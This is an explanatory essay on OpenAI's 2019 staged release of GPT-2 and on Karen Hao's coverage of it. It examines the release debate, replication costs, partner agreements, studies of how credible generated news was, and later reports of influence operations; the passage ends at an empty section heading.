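# Karen Hao's August 2019 report on OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2

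## GPT-2 and OpenAI's decision to hold it back, February to August 2019

GPT-2 is a language model, a program that learns to predict the next piece of text and can therefore write text. OpenAI, an artificial intelligence laboratory in San Francisco, announced it on 14 February 2019 but declined to publish the full version because its staff feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse. By late August the lab had published three smaller versions, in increasing order of size. *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), by the AI reporter Karen Hao, appeared in MIT Technology Review on 29 August and covered the third version and the lab's assessment of its decision.

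OpenAI began as a nonprofit with the declared aim of building artificial general intelligence, which it defines as autonomous systems that do most economically valuable work better than people. In March 2019, between the first and second GPT-2 releases, it set up a company that could take outside investment and pay investors a capped return. Kahn (2019), in *This Article Is Fake News. But It's Also The Work of AI*, therefore called OpenAI a nonprofit in February, while Hao called it a small for-profit in August. Both labels were fair when published, though the nonprofit's board still controlled the new company.

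### What GPT-2 could write

A language model is a network of numbers, called parameters, that start at random values. During training, it processes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. The training program then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the word that did come next. After enough text, the parameters encode a good deal about grammar, style and facts, because these help predict the next word. To write, the trained model takes a prompt, draws a word from the likelier candidates, adds it to the text and predicts again.

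OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in 40GB of web text, about 8 million pages. To keep out junk, the lab used only pages linked from posts on the forum site Reddit with at least three points of "karma", a rough sign that someone had found the link worth reading (OpenAI, *Better language models and their implications*, 2019). The full model has about 1.5 billion parameters, a measure of its size, which is more than ten times as many as its predecessor, GPT. Little else about it was new, and Ryan Lowe, a McGill University doctoral student and former OpenAI intern, saw "no algorithmic contribution" in the work. But in *OpenAI's GPT-2*, Lowe (2019) recalled hunting through the output of a 2016 dialogue system for a single plausible sentence, and found GPT-2's coherence startling by comparison.

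GPT-2's best-known sample starts from a two-sentence prompt about scientists who discover English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. GPT-2 continued it as a news story and named the discoverer as Dr. Jorge Pérez of the University of La Paz. In *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford thesis on how AI researchers share their work, Shevlane points out that this took more than syntax, since the name and the employer both suit the setting. The sample also mistakenly gives the unicorns four horns.

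That mixture was typical of GPT-2, which also repeated itself, changed the subject abruptly and sometimes described fires burning under water. OpenAI estimated that about half the samples were reasonable on topics common in the training text, such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus, but the model could do badly on technical or obscure ones. Will Knight, who reported the launch in MIT Technology Review's *An AI that writes convincing prose risks mass-producing fake news* (2019), got a fluent bulletin about Russia declaring war on the United States, but also a lot of superficially coherent gibberish. OpenAI had picked its showcase samples by hand, but it also published hundreds of raw ones and stated how many tries each showcase sample had taken, which Lowe thought better than the field's usual practice. In OpenAI's own check, GPT-2's samples shared less wording with the training text than a held-out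 set of human writing did, so the model was not simply reciting.

### The February announcement

OpenAI listed four misuses: misleading news articles, impersonation of people online, automated production of abusive or faked social media posts, and automated spam and phishing. People already did all of this by hand, but OpenAI feared that a program able to write on demand would make such campaigns cheap enough for many more people to run.

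OpenAI therefore published a research paper, code for generating text, and the smallest of the four models it had trained. It withheld the dataset, the training code and the weights of the three larger models. The weights, which are a model's learned parameters, matter most here because anyone who has them can run and alter the model without the developer. One way to alter it is fine-tuning, which means training it further on a narrower set of texts. OpenAI had fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews to produce reviews for a chosen star rating and product category, an ability with clear commercial appeal to spammers.

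AI researchers normally posted code and trained models alongside their papers so that others could check and extend the work. By withholding weights, OpenAI departed from this practice. It wanted to reopen the debate about publication norms, the field's shared expectations about what to publish, when and to whom. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI had already predicted that safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing. It presented the GPT-2 decision as an experiment and admitted in the announcement that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today".

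Shevlane later interviewed some of the people involved and gave them pseudonyms. "Cameron", a senior member of OpenAI, remembered sitting in an airport around the turn of the year, generating fake news about Theresa May and Brexit, and realising how good the model had become. Others had urged the lab not to release it before the American midterm elections of November 2018. Besides the concern about misuse, Cameron called the decision "a symbolic thing", because if the field did not start changing its norms while the stakes still looked laughable, it would not be ready five years later. OpenAI also wanted to frame the subject before a competitor released such a system in the usual way. In January 2019 Google researchers had listed realistic long articles among the possible uses of a related model.

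### Precaution or publicity stunt

VentureBeat reported that month that critics including François Chollet, who created the widely used programming library Keras, had called the decision an irresponsible, fear-mongering publicity stunt. Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, argued in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* that it was justified. He worried most about astroturfing, the faking of grass-roots support. The mass of fake comments against net neutrality sent to the US communications regulator had been detected because their wording was nearly identical, but a language model could vary the wording of every comment at almost no cost.

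The two sides disagreed partly about whether GPT-2 was special enough to withhold, and each could cite a different test result. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word. It is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among, so lower is better. On a standard set of Wikipedia articles, GPT-2 scored 17.5 against a previous best of 18.3. Shevlane quotes one researcher who joked that an improvement of 0.8 had apparently made the model dangerous. On LAMBADA, a test in which the right word depends on a long preceding passage, the score fell from 99 to 8.6. Zelikman relied on the LAMBADA result, which was reasonable because a fake article has to stay coherent over a long passage.

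Richard Socher, then chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, doubted the danger. "You don't need AI to create fake news," he told MIT Technology Review, because people can easily do it themselves. Lowe, by contrast, argued that governments can hire thousands of people to post comments but smaller groups cannot, so automation would let more groups run large campaigns and let states expand the ones they already run. Hugh Zhang, writing in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, drew the opposite lesson from Photoshop. He argued that faked photographs lose most of their power once everyone knows that photographs can be faked, and that the same would happen with text.

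How much OpenAI could achieve by withholding GPT-2 depended on what it would cost another group to train a comparable model from the published description. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, estimated that cost the day after the announcement in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019). The estimate was 80 graphics processors for a month, about $50,000 in rented computing, which Howard doubled to allow for trial and error. At that price, Howard argued, the delay would last perhaps a couple of months and would restrict students and small organisations, while a foreign government bent on disrupting an election could pay. Anima Anandkumar, Nvidia's director of machine learning research, made the same complaint more sharply in a live discussion with OpenAI researchers on the programme This Week in ML and AI. VentureBeat reported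 Anandkumar's view that the policy hurt researchers with the fewest resources and did little to stop malicious actors.

Zelikman conceded nearly all of this and expected a copy online within months. He defended the delay because of what lawmakers and researchers might do with the time. OpenAI had likewise claimed only that its strategy would initially limit who could reproduce the model and give the field more time for discussion. Howard set out both sides but did not know whether OpenAI should release the model.

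On OpenAI's motive, Lowe noted that it had given journalists access to the model, that a nonprofit gains donations from publicity, and that outsiders could not tell whether influence was the real aim. Cameron's account suggests that the decision was both a "stunt" and a "precaution", though the two camps treated these as opposing explanations. OpenAI wanted attention, at least from other researchers, and was also worried. But Cameron was speaking after the event and had an interest in how the decision looked.

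### Three releases in six months

OpenAI published the models in this order during 2019:

| Date | Parameters | Share of the full 1,558M | Published alongside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124M | 8% | Research paper, code for generating text |
| May | 355M | 23% | Sample outputs from all four sizes, part of the training text, a simple detector |
| 20 August | 774M | 50% | The August version of the six-month report, a template for sharing agreements |

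A detector is a program that estimates whether a model wrote a given text. Older accounts give the first two model sizes as 117M and 345M because OpenAI had miscounted. It corrected the figures by August. OpenAI released the full model in November.

OpenAI explained its reasoning in the August version of its six-month report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) wrote that larger models are easier to misuse because they produce coherent text more reliably. In a staged release, a lab publishes the weights of successively larger versions of a model, with time between them to study the effects. The lab can watch what people do with the smaller version and use the findings when deciding on the next.

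If bad actors ignore a small model because it writes poorly, their lack of interest is weak evidence that they would ignore a model that writes well. OpenAI partly addressed this problem with its second mechanism, research partnerships, in which chosen outside groups signed an agreement and got access to an unreleased model for study. Some partners received the model itself. Others used it through a secure interface, similar to later API access, in which customers send text to the developer's servers and never hold the weights. By August there were four partners: Cornell University, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin.

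OpenAI based its release schedule on more than evidence from the smaller model. In May it listed several factors behind the 355M release, including demand for beneficial uses, the amount of human effort the model still needed, and the likelihood that others would soon publish something similar. It judged that many groups could already train a model of that size, and to that extent withholding it was no longer useful.

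### When staging became the plan

Hao wrote that OpenAI "revised its stance" in May, from withholding the model to staged release. The August version of the six-month report doesn't mention this change. Solaiman and colleagues wrote, "We chose a staged release process, releasing the smallest model in February".

OpenAI's February text supports Hao's account. OpenAI wrote, "We are not releasing the trained model," and said it was publishing "only" a much smaller one. It named no later stages or conditions for them, and committed only to discussing the strategy publicly again in six months. Howard copied out the key sentence on the release strategy a day later, and it matches the wording on OpenAI's site, so the lab did not quietly revise that sentence afterwards. In the May update, which sits below the original post, OpenAI began with "We're implementing two mechanisms", staged release and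 partnerships, as one would introduce something new. In the next sentence it described the 355M model as "a next step in staged release", which retrospectively made the February release the first step.

Still, OpenAI had not ruled out releasing the larger models. Its notes accompanying the code before May were more provisional in tone than the blog post. OpenAI wrote in them that it had released only the small model "for now" and was "still considering release of the larger models". Two of its researchers, Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage, said in February that the lab had considered giving vetted partners access, according to VentureBeat, so one of May's two mechanisms was already under discussion. Brundage had also been lead author of a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI, which raised the question of whether researchers should abstain from publishing some findings "or merely delay" them.

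In February, OpenAI called its approach "responsible disclosure". The term comes from computer security, where someone who finds a flaw warns those affected, gives them time to prepare, and then publishes the details. Taken literally, it meant that OpenAI would eventually release the model, but few readers understood it that way, and the digital-rights group EFF objected to OpenAI using the analogy at all.

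Shevlane takes a middle position, saying that the February policy looked like partial release, with a hint that OpenAI might return to the question, and that the May update "clarified" that it was staged. "Clarified" is generous, since Cameron's own description of the February aim was that the lab "wanted to withhold release". Most likely, OpenAI had decided in February to hold the larger models back but not for how long, and settled on stages some time in the following weeks. Hao's date is therefore right for the policy, although "revised its stance" makes the change sound a little sharper than it was. The August report describes the order of events fairly but describes poorly what the lab had announced. By November OpenAI was writing of "our original staged release plan", though the original post contains no such plan.

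OpenAI came to present GPT-2 as a test case for staged release, but it announced the method only after the first stage was over, which affects how much the episode can prove. In August, with one stage left, OpenAI said that findings from a partner or malicious use of the 774M version could change its plan to publish the full model. It did not say how serious either would have to be.

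## What Hao's article reported and whom it quoted

Hao's article in MIT Technology Review is nine paragraphs long. Hao recounted the release and summarised the August version of the six-month report in the first five, and quoted five people in the last four. Hao described the response as "mixed" and did not say who was right.

### Headline, history and summary

The headline is harsher than the article. "Fake-news-spewing AI" describes the model by one of the misuses OpenAI feared, and the illustration shows John F. Kennedy delivering a fake speech. Yet Hao reported that OpenAI had found no attempts at malicious use, and that people were using GPT-2 to complete code and correct grammar. Editors often write headlines, so this one is weak evidence of Hao's own view, but her opening sentence leans the same way. She wrote that OpenAI "catapulted itself into the public eye" with a model "so good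 at generating fake news" that the lab decided not to release it, which suggests both danger and self-promotion. Hao then reported that in February some saw the decision as a precaution and others as a publicity stunt, before giving OpenAI's own view that it was an important experiment in handling high-stakes research.

Hao's account of the stages agrees with OpenAI's figures, but its use of the word "code" could mislead. Hao wrote that OpenAI had been withholding "the full code" and had now released "the most recent code". The code for generating text had been public since February, and in August OpenAI released a larger set of weights.

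Hao briefly summarized OpenAI's August report, which said that staged release and research partnerships were worth repeating, that OpenAI's partners had quantified previously speculative threats, and that other researchers had started work on detection. OpenAI therefore judged that releasing the 774M model would do more good than harm. This was OpenAI's assessment of its own decision, and Hao attributed it to the report. Hao added one objection from unnamed "other researchers", that successful replications had made the withholding pointless.

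### The five people quoted

Hao introduced the quotations as responses to the report, but none of the five people mentions it in the words quoted. They were judging the release strategy. Hao divided the outsiders into those who praised OpenAI (Peter Eckersley), those who remained critical (Vanya Cohen) and those who were "more measured" (Chip Huyen and Oren Etzioni). She quoted Jack Clark of OpenAI last.

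That order makes Cohen look more isolated than the quotations justify. Huyen also thought the staged release had been of little use in this case, and Etzioni did not say whether it had worked. Among the outsiders, only Eckersley called it useful. All five worked in AI. Hao quoted nobody from a social media company or a group that tracks disinformation, and nobody who thought the 774M model was too dangerous to release.

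Eckersley was director of research at the Partnership on AI, an association of companies and nonprofits that works on AI practices. Hao told readers that OpenAI was a member, but the two organisations had also worked together on publication norms. Solaiman and colleagues wrote in the August version of the report that they had co-hosted a discussion in March and begun a joint project in June. Eckersley called the staged release "a useful experiment" because it had gathered the field to debate these matters, so the praise was partly for a debate that Eckersley's own organisation had helped to run.

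Hao's paraphrase also goes further than the quotation. Hao wrote that some people credited OpenAI with introducing new norms, but Eckersley said only that the debate had revealed "many subtle pieces that need to be gotten right". Showing that the experiment was useful would require evidence that labs learned something from the staged release that they could not have learned from debate alone. OpenAI made this harder to show by not saying beforehand what would count as failure.

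Cohen, a recent master's graduate of Brown University, had helped build and publish a replication of GPT-2 a week before the article appeared. In Cohen's view, withholding the model slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, because the best available tool for identifying text written by a large language model is that same model. Both delays could in principle be measured. But if GPT-2 was easy to replicate, people building detectors could replicate it too. The argument works best if those people had less money than the people they were trying to stop, which was Anandkumar's complaint in February. OpenAI had partly met the need in May by publishing about 250,000 samples for each model size and sampling setting, including the full model, so detector builders could study the full model's output but not the model itself.

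Huyen, a deep learning engineer at the chip company Nvidia, said that staging GPT-2's release had not been particularly useful, because the work was "very easily replicable". Working at Nvidia may have made replication look easier than it was elsewhere. OpenAI noted that Nvidia's researchers had just trained a GPT-2-type model with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times the size of GPT-2.

Huyen also claimed that the episode might set a precedent: "People will see staged release as an alternative option." There was already some evidence for this in August. OpenAI listed two groups that had explicitly adopted a similar approach: the software company Hugging Face, and a joint team from the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and the University of Washington. The Israeli company AI21 Labs had also published only a 345M version of its text generator, noting that this matched the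 public versions of other models. These examples cover only a few months, so the later record is a better test of the claim.

Etzioni ran the Allen Institute, whose researchers had released Grover, a model that both writes and detects fake news articles, in stages. He applauded OpenAI's intent but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Publicity was part of the method if OpenAI wanted to change how other labs behaved, and Etzioni's own institute was among those that followed. But if OpenAI mainly wanted to keep the model away from spammers, quietly releasing the small version would have worked as well and perhaps better. In the November version of the report, Solaiman and colleagues wrote that they had seen people on public forums discuss misusing GPT-2, which they believed was prompted by media attention after the February announcement. That supports Etzioni's criticism, although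 the discussion had declined by mid-May.

Clark, OpenAI's policy director and a co-author of the report, looked furthest ahead. Clark argued that if researchers ever build artificial general intelligence, they will need many "historical examples from within AI" of how to handle high-stakes research, and that somebody has to create those examples if none exist. Replication does not weaken this defence, because a rehearsal can be worthwhile even when the stakes are low. But almost any outcome would support it, since a badly handled release is also a historical example. Testing the claim requires asking whether later developers used the GPT-2 record and acted differently because of it. Hao ended with Clark's argument and no reply from a critic, returning to the first paragraph's idea of an important experiment.

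Huyen and Cohen were also less separate from OpenAI than a reader might assume. Huyen had given feedback on drafts of the report, and Solaiman and colleagues thanked Huyen in the August version and Cohen as well in the November one. OpenAI deserves credit for consulting critics, and doing so does not seem to have softened what either of them told Hao.

### How hard it was to replicate GPT-2

On 20 August, OpenAI wrote that nobody had yet publicly released a language model with 1,558M parameters. In the same post, it said it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, but it did not name them or say what sizes they had trained. Other groups may have replicated the model without telling OpenAI, because such conversations involve proprietary systems and it was often unclear whom to approach. In the August version of the report, Solaiman and colleagues wrote that they had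 been "largely unable to retrieve statuses of replication efforts".

By August several groups could build the model, but nobody could download it. The delay therefore mainly hindered would-be abusers with low or moderate skills and resources, as Solaiman and colleagues expected.

OpenAI presented the absence of a public copy as a sign that labs could coordinate. Companies also have commercial reasons for keeping models private, so that absence is weak evidence of a new norm. The reasoning of Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, is better documented. *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (Leahy, 2019), published in June, describes how Leahy built a replication in about 200 hours, mostly during April and May, with no previous experience of this type of model. Google lent the computing power through a free research programme. Leahy spent another €600 to €800 on cloud services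 and promised to publish the weights on 1 July unless someone gave a convincing reason not to.

After discussions with other researchers, Leahy decided against publishing the model. By then OpenAI had helped evaluate it, and the results were poor. Leahy's *Addendum* (2019) gives a perplexity of 109 on LAMBADA, the long-passage test, against 8.6 for GPT-2. Leahy doubted that the replication was as dangerous as the small model OpenAI had released in February. But Leahy thought that someone could use the replication as a shortcut to a better model, and that publishing it would undermine the case for caution.

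Eckersley and Clark could both cite Leahy as someone whom the debate had persuaded to hold a model back, though Leahy gave up little by doing so, since the model was weak. The failure is also evidence against Huyen's "very easily". Leahy had at least as much computing power as OpenAI and followed its paper closely, but had to guess at details such as how OpenAI had varied the learning rate (the size of each adjustment during training). The missing training code slowed at least one capable person down, though Leahy believed the faults were easy to fix.

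The first public replication at full size appeared two days after OpenAI's August release, on 22 August according to PromptRiskDB, an online catalogue of AI security incidents and exercises. Cohen and Aaron Gokaslan, who were or had recently been master's students at Brown, led the work. They and their colleagues wrote in *OpenGPT-2* that they wanted to show that two students with no experience in language modelling could replicate the model, and that an "overwhelming number of interested parties" could therefore do the same.

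The Brown team took the Grover team's code, changed the training objective to match GPT-2's and left most of the settings alone. Etzioni's institute had withheld Grover's larger versions, but its code helped the Brown team reproduce the model that OpenAI was withholding. For training text, the team collected pages linked from well-rated Reddit posts, as OpenAI had done. It removed Wikipedia articles, because researchers use them to test models, and then discarded near-duplicates, non-English text and very short documents. The model had perplexities similar to GPT-2's on most of the datasets the team tried. The team had tried several times to reach the GPT-2 researchers with technical questions, without success, despite OpenAI's emphasis on communication between groups.

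Gokaslan and colleagues put the cost of training at about $50,000, the same as Howard's February estimate. This figure was the market value of the computing, which Google again supplied free, and it covered only training with the finished code, not earlier trials. The students' main advantage was access to Google's programme, since a spammer would have had to rent the machines.

The dataset stayed in use longer than the model. In Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral* (2023), Gokaslan said that OpenWebText had become a de facto industry standard because OpenAI never released its own data or training code. The dataset was the most downloaded of some 20,000 open datasets on Hugging Face from February into April 2023, with a peak of about 1.2 million downloads a month. Facebook had also used it to develop the language model RoBERTa.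 OpenAI then built its November 2019 detector on RoBERTa, so the detector drew on data that two students had collected to get round OpenAI's restrictions. This somewhat supports Cohen's view that openness helps defenders.

Training a model of GPT-2's class now costs less than a restaurant meal for two. Willison (2026) quotes Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, on the estimated cost of OpenAI's 2019 training run and on what it took to beat GPT-2 in January 2026. Karpathy's nanochat project trains small models from scratch. RepoPilot, a site that describes software projects, lists a faster nanochat run from March.

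| Date | Training run | Hardware and time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's GPT-2, as priced by Karpathy | 32 Google TPU chips, 7 days | about $43,000 |
| August 2019 | OpenGPT-2 | Google cloud computing | about $50,000 |
| January 2026 | nanochat | 8 Nvidia H100 chips, 3.04 hours | about $73 |
| March 2026 | nanochat | 8 Nvidia H100 chips, 1.65 hours | about $40 at January's hourly rate |

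Karpathy compared the models by their average score on 22 tests, so nanochat matches GPT-2 in ability but is not a copy of it. The cost of training a model to match GPT-2 on this measure has fallen by a factor of about 2.5 every year, so a barrier that depends on training cost would have fallen by more than half within a year even if nobody had published anything.

Huyen was right that GPT-2 could be replicated, and by August "easily" was fair for anyone with enough computing power. But a full-size copy took just over six months to become public, longer than the couple of months Howard had expected. After 22 August there was little left to protect, but OpenAI held back its own full model until November. It acknowledged that others had released larger models by then, and that it had continued the staged release to complete the test case. In those last months, the policy was much more useful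 for Clark's purpose than as a precaution.

### What the research partners agreed to

Hao mentioned the research partnerships only briefly and named just one of the four partners, Cornell University, where researchers were studying how easily people are persuaded by generated disinformation. Among the other three, a centre on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies was examining how extremists might use GPT-2. The University of Oregon was developing prompts to reveal the model's biases. The University of Texas at Austin was testing whether statistical methods could still detect GPT-2's text after the model was fine-tuned on specialised material, and whether a detector built for one language model would work on another.

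OpenAI published a generic version of the legal agreement so that other organisations could copy it. Solaiman and colleagues summarised its main terms in an appendix to the report:

- The partner may use the model only for approved research uses, which a separate exhibit lists for each partner. It may not pass the model on, use it commercially or publish derivative works without permission.
- The partner updates OpenAI on its research every four weeks and writes a report at the end.
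- The partner sends OpenAI any manuscript for safety review 30 days before submitting it to a publisher, and may not publish without written approval. OpenAI may refuse approval only on safety grounds.
- OpenAI's liability is "significantly limited", while the partner's is unlimited.
- Either side may end the agreement with 30 days' written notice.

Some of this is to be expected when a lab shares a model it considers dangerous. A partner that leaked the weights would have defeated the purpose of withholding them, and a paper with detailed instructions for misuse could do harm. Limiting refusals to safety grounds also protects partners, because OpenAI could not block a paper merely for being unflattering.

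But the protection is weakest for the findings that most need it. If a partner found that GPT-2 was easy to misuse, the finding would embarrass OpenAI, which could plausibly call it unsafe to publish. The summary of terms includes no outside arbiter for such a dispute. The approved-uses clause meant that a partner who found an unexpected problem might need permission to pursue it. The rule on derivative works would probably cover fine-tuned versions of GPT-2, which the Texas project depended on. Unlimited liability also gives a university's lawyers a reason to prefer cautious projects.

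There is no sign that OpenAI used these powers to suppress anything. By August, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain of the Cornell project had published their results in the magazine Foreign Affairs, and OpenAI said that findings of this kind made it more cautious about releasing language models. But the public would not know about a study that a partner never proposed or a paper that OpenAI refused to approve.

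In the August version of OpenAI's report, Solaiman and colleagues wrote that each model-sharing agreement had needed detailed negotiation and that they had found no standard way to share models. Their assessment was more guarded than Hao's summary suggests. They proposed vetting researchers once for access to several models, as some genetics databases do. They also warned that every extra partner raises the risk of a leak, and that private sharing could disadvantage researchers without much computing power.

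The partners also worked more closely with OpenAI as the project went on. In August, Solaiman and colleagues thanked Kreps, McCain and two Middlebury researchers, Jason Blazakis and Alex Newhouse, for feedback, and in November all four were co-authors of the report. Their findings are expert evidence about GPT-2 from people with unusual access to it, but they are not an independent audit of OpenAI's decision.

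## The evidence on fake news, misuse and detection

Hao reported three findings from the August version of the six-month report. Readers believed GPT-2's articles nearly as often as those of the New York Times, OpenAI had found no attempts at malicious use, and researchers outside the partnerships had begun working on detection. All three are roughly right, but Hao left out caveats that OpenAI and its partners had included.

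### How believable readers found GPT-2's articles

The credibility result came from Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain of the Cornell project. Hao wrote in MIT Technology Review that readers "on average" took GPT-2's output for genuine news nearly as often as they did the Times. In its August post, OpenAI reported rates of 72% for GPT-2 "in one cohort" and 83% for the Times, and noted in a footnote that a person had selected the samples.

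Kreps and McCain described the experiment in a Foreign Affairs article, which Majalla's *Not Your Father's Bots* reprints. They gave GPT-2 the first two paragraphs of a Times report about the American seizure of a North Korean cargo ship and had it write 20 continuations. They used the 355M model, then the largest public version, and picked the three most convincing results. About 500 people read the two real paragraphs, followed either by one of the three continuations or by the rest of the Times article.

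The best continuation scored 72% and the worst 58%. In the August version of the six-month report, Solaiman and colleagues gave a figure of about 66% for this model, well short of 83%. Hao's "on average" fits the larger models better. Articles from the 774M and 1.5B versions scored around 75%, which Solaiman and colleagues called statistically similar to real Times articles. But a person had chosen those too, keeping the three or four most readable of every 20. Survey respondents also judged whether a story was credible, not whether a journalist had written it.

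The texts were rougher than these scores suggest. Kreps, McCain and Brundage later reported this experiment and two others in a peer-reviewed journal article, *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate* (2020). Its appendix gives examples of the errors they tried to filter out, two of which appear in the articles that participants read. One article makes Ted Lieu, a real congressman, chairman of a committee that does not exist. Another explains "DPRK", the abbreviation of North Korea's official name, as the initials of Kim Jong Un's father. Most readers in every group still rated their article credible. Paid survey-takers may have skimmed, but so do many people reading news online. In a Brookings commentary, *Taking GPT-2 head-to-head with the New York Times*, Kreps and McCain wrote that readers could spot factual and grammatical errors and still judge a story authentic.

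Selecting good articles takes labour, so a propagandist would save less than OpenAI feared. In October 2019 Kreps and McCain ran a test without a human editor. OpenAI used each of three models to generate 300 articles from the first sentence of the same Times report. A short program removed advertisements, newsletter notices and unfinished last sentences, but discarded no articles. About 200 people per model each read a different article and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was from 1 to 4. Kreps and McCain added the three ratings and converted the total to a scale from 1 to 10.

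| Model | Average score | Gain over the next smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| 355M | 6.07 | |
| 774M | 6.72 | 0.65 |
| 1.5B | 6.91 | 0.19 |

A reader who answered "somewhat" to all three questions would give a score of 7, so readers on average found the full model's unedited articles close to somewhat believable. Many respondents could not follow the logic of the articles. One complained of a story in which the United States and North Korea had fought two long nuclear wars. Several suspected fake news, but nobody suggested that the author was a machine. The test included no real article, so it does not show how much less believable the unedited articles were than real ones from the Times.

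OpenAI treated the small gain in believability from the 774M model to the 1.5B model as a reason to release the larger one. The 774M model was already public, so releasing the 1.5B model could do further harm only through what it added, which would be little if readers found its articles hardly more believable. With 200 readers per model, Kreps and McCain could not distinguish the gain from chance.

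This reasoning is sound, but the evidence is one news story about one ship. Kreps and McCain expected the difference to become statistically significant with more respondents. Average credibility is also a poor guide to how many articles a propagandist would have to discard. The larger gain came between the 355M and 774M models, and OpenAI had already released the 774M model in August, two months before this test. It did have results for selected articles by then, and they pointed the same way. A lab that compares each model only with the last one it released can approve several modest gains that add up to a large one.

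In another of the three experiments, Kreps and colleagues used immigration stories from the Huffington Post, Fox News and the Associated Press. Participants read the original, a GPT-2 version, or a GPT-2 version with a warning that it might contain false or AI-generated content. Participants found stories that suited their own party more credible, even when they didn't know which outlet the stories came from, but no version changed their views on immigration. The warning made Republicans trust the Huffington Post version less, but it didn't change Democrats' already low opinion of the Fox version.

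That result is fairly reassuring about a single article, but it is weaker evidence about a long campaign. Kreps and McCain pointed out in their commentary that Russia's Internet Research Agency had tried in 2016 to entrench opinions, not change them. OpenAI also had a stake in the research, since Miles Brundage of OpenAI was a co-author.

Later evidence suggests that readers no longer trust fake articles more when people write them. *Trust in Disinformation Narratives* (2025) measured how much people trusted fake articles about climate change, gender and vaccines, some written by people and some by AI. They trusted both equally, except that they trusted the AI-written articles more when these opposed vaccines. This comparison is more useful than one with Times articles, because a propagandist who didn't use a language model would hire someone to write fake articles.

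### What OpenAI found when it looked for misuse

Hao wrote that OpenAI "had not yet found any attempts of malicious use". In the August version of their report, Solaiman and colleagues said more narrowly that they had found no direct misuse in publicly accessible forums. They had found people discussing misuse, and "a small number of cases of explicit public plans for misuse". They thought the people discussing misuse understood too little about machine learning to carry out a serious attack.

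OpenAI sorted possible abusers into three tiers by skill and resources: amateurs, programmers who could build something like a spam tool, and well-funded groups such as state-backed ones. It could watch the lower two tiers on forums. State-backed groups were much harder to observe, and OpenAI said it could not devote significant resources to fighting them. The search was therefore weakest for the groups most able to use the model, and OpenAI knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models. OpenAI kept its monitoring methods secret so that the people it was watching could not adapt. This was reasonable, but it meant outsiders could not judge how thorough the search had been.

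In August, Solaiman and colleagues concluded that they had seen "minimal potential for misuse". They changed this to "minimal evidence of planned misuse" in the November version, apparently because they had noticed that they could not establish more than that by monitoring forums.

That autumn, OpenAI's partners at the Middlebury Institute showed that GPT-2 had more than minimal potential for misuse. They fine-tuned it on white supremacist, jihadist Islamist, Marxist-Leninist and anarchist extremist writing. GPT-2 quickly picked up the vocabulary of each source and mostly kept to its ideology. It did lapse at times, for instance by generating text in favor of opposing arguments that a source had presented in order to rebut them. The Middlebury team had not yet tested whether readers would take the text for real propaganda or whether it would recruit anyone. Its finding concerns what extremists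 could do with GPT-2 and is not evidence that they had used it.

Publishing the weights made later misuse harder to trace, because no developer sees the prompts when someone runs GPT-2 on a private computer, and the text it writes carries no label. Researchers can estimate how much machine-written text is in circulation, but identifying which model wrote it is much harder. *Machine-Made Media* (2023) applied a detector to articles from 3,074 news and misinformation sites and classified 1.07% of those from January 2022 as machine-written. The average was 0.88% on mainstream sites and 0.39% on misinformation sites. More than two years after the release of the full GPT-2, these figures showed no sign that misinformation sites were using language models more than mainstream sites were.

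These levels are uncertain, since a detector that wrongly flagged one human article in a hundred would produce a figure of about 1% even if no articles were machine-written. The trend is more informative. Machine-written articles increased markedly on misinformation sites during 2022 and 2023, and the number of these sites with at least one such article rose from 110 to 179. *Machine-Made Media* also found 570 articles containing stray chatbot messages, such as "as an AI language model" or mentions of a September 2021 cutoff date. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and is not a chatbot, so those articles almost certainly came from later systems.

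### Language models in influence operations

A company that runs a model on its own servers can see much more of how people use it. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), a threat report from June, describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. One group posed as Americans and asked ChatGPT for short comments and images blaming data centres for higher electricity bills. It also asked for code to automate logins on several social media platforms and for help editing work reports about the campaign. The other group asked for comments and cartoons attacking US tariffs.

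OpenAI found no evidence that either campaign had spread meaningfully beyond its own accounts, and most of the posts it identified got little or no response. One account had posted the same images as fake accounts in an earlier operation, but OpenAI did not consider this enough to establish a connection. In August 2026, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), the company banned accounts promoting a self-described "expert community" based in Israel.

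OpenAI was therefore right in 2019 that people would use language models to fake social media posts. The June campaigns resemble the astroturfing that Zelikman had worried about in February 2019. But although the operators could produce text easily, they still needed convincing accounts and people willing to read their posts. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, published in February 2026, reports that such groups typically combine AI with older tools such as websites and social media accounts, and may use different AI models at different stages.

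Developers can also refuse requests made through their own servers. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reported that ChatGPT would not help someone associated with Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. Nobody can block requests to GPT-2 in this way, because its users have the weights.

All these reports describe OpenAI's own products, and OpenAI has an interest in showing that it catches abusers. It was also a target, as fake accounts that it linked to the tariff campaign claimed from late 2025 that their ChatGPT data had been compromised. OpenAI cannot see operators who run other models themselves, and it acknowledged that China's strategy for "cyber special operations" emphasises Chinese models with published weights, run locally. The cases it caught may therefore be unrepresentative, and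 it may have missed the more careful operators.

### Three ways to detect generated text

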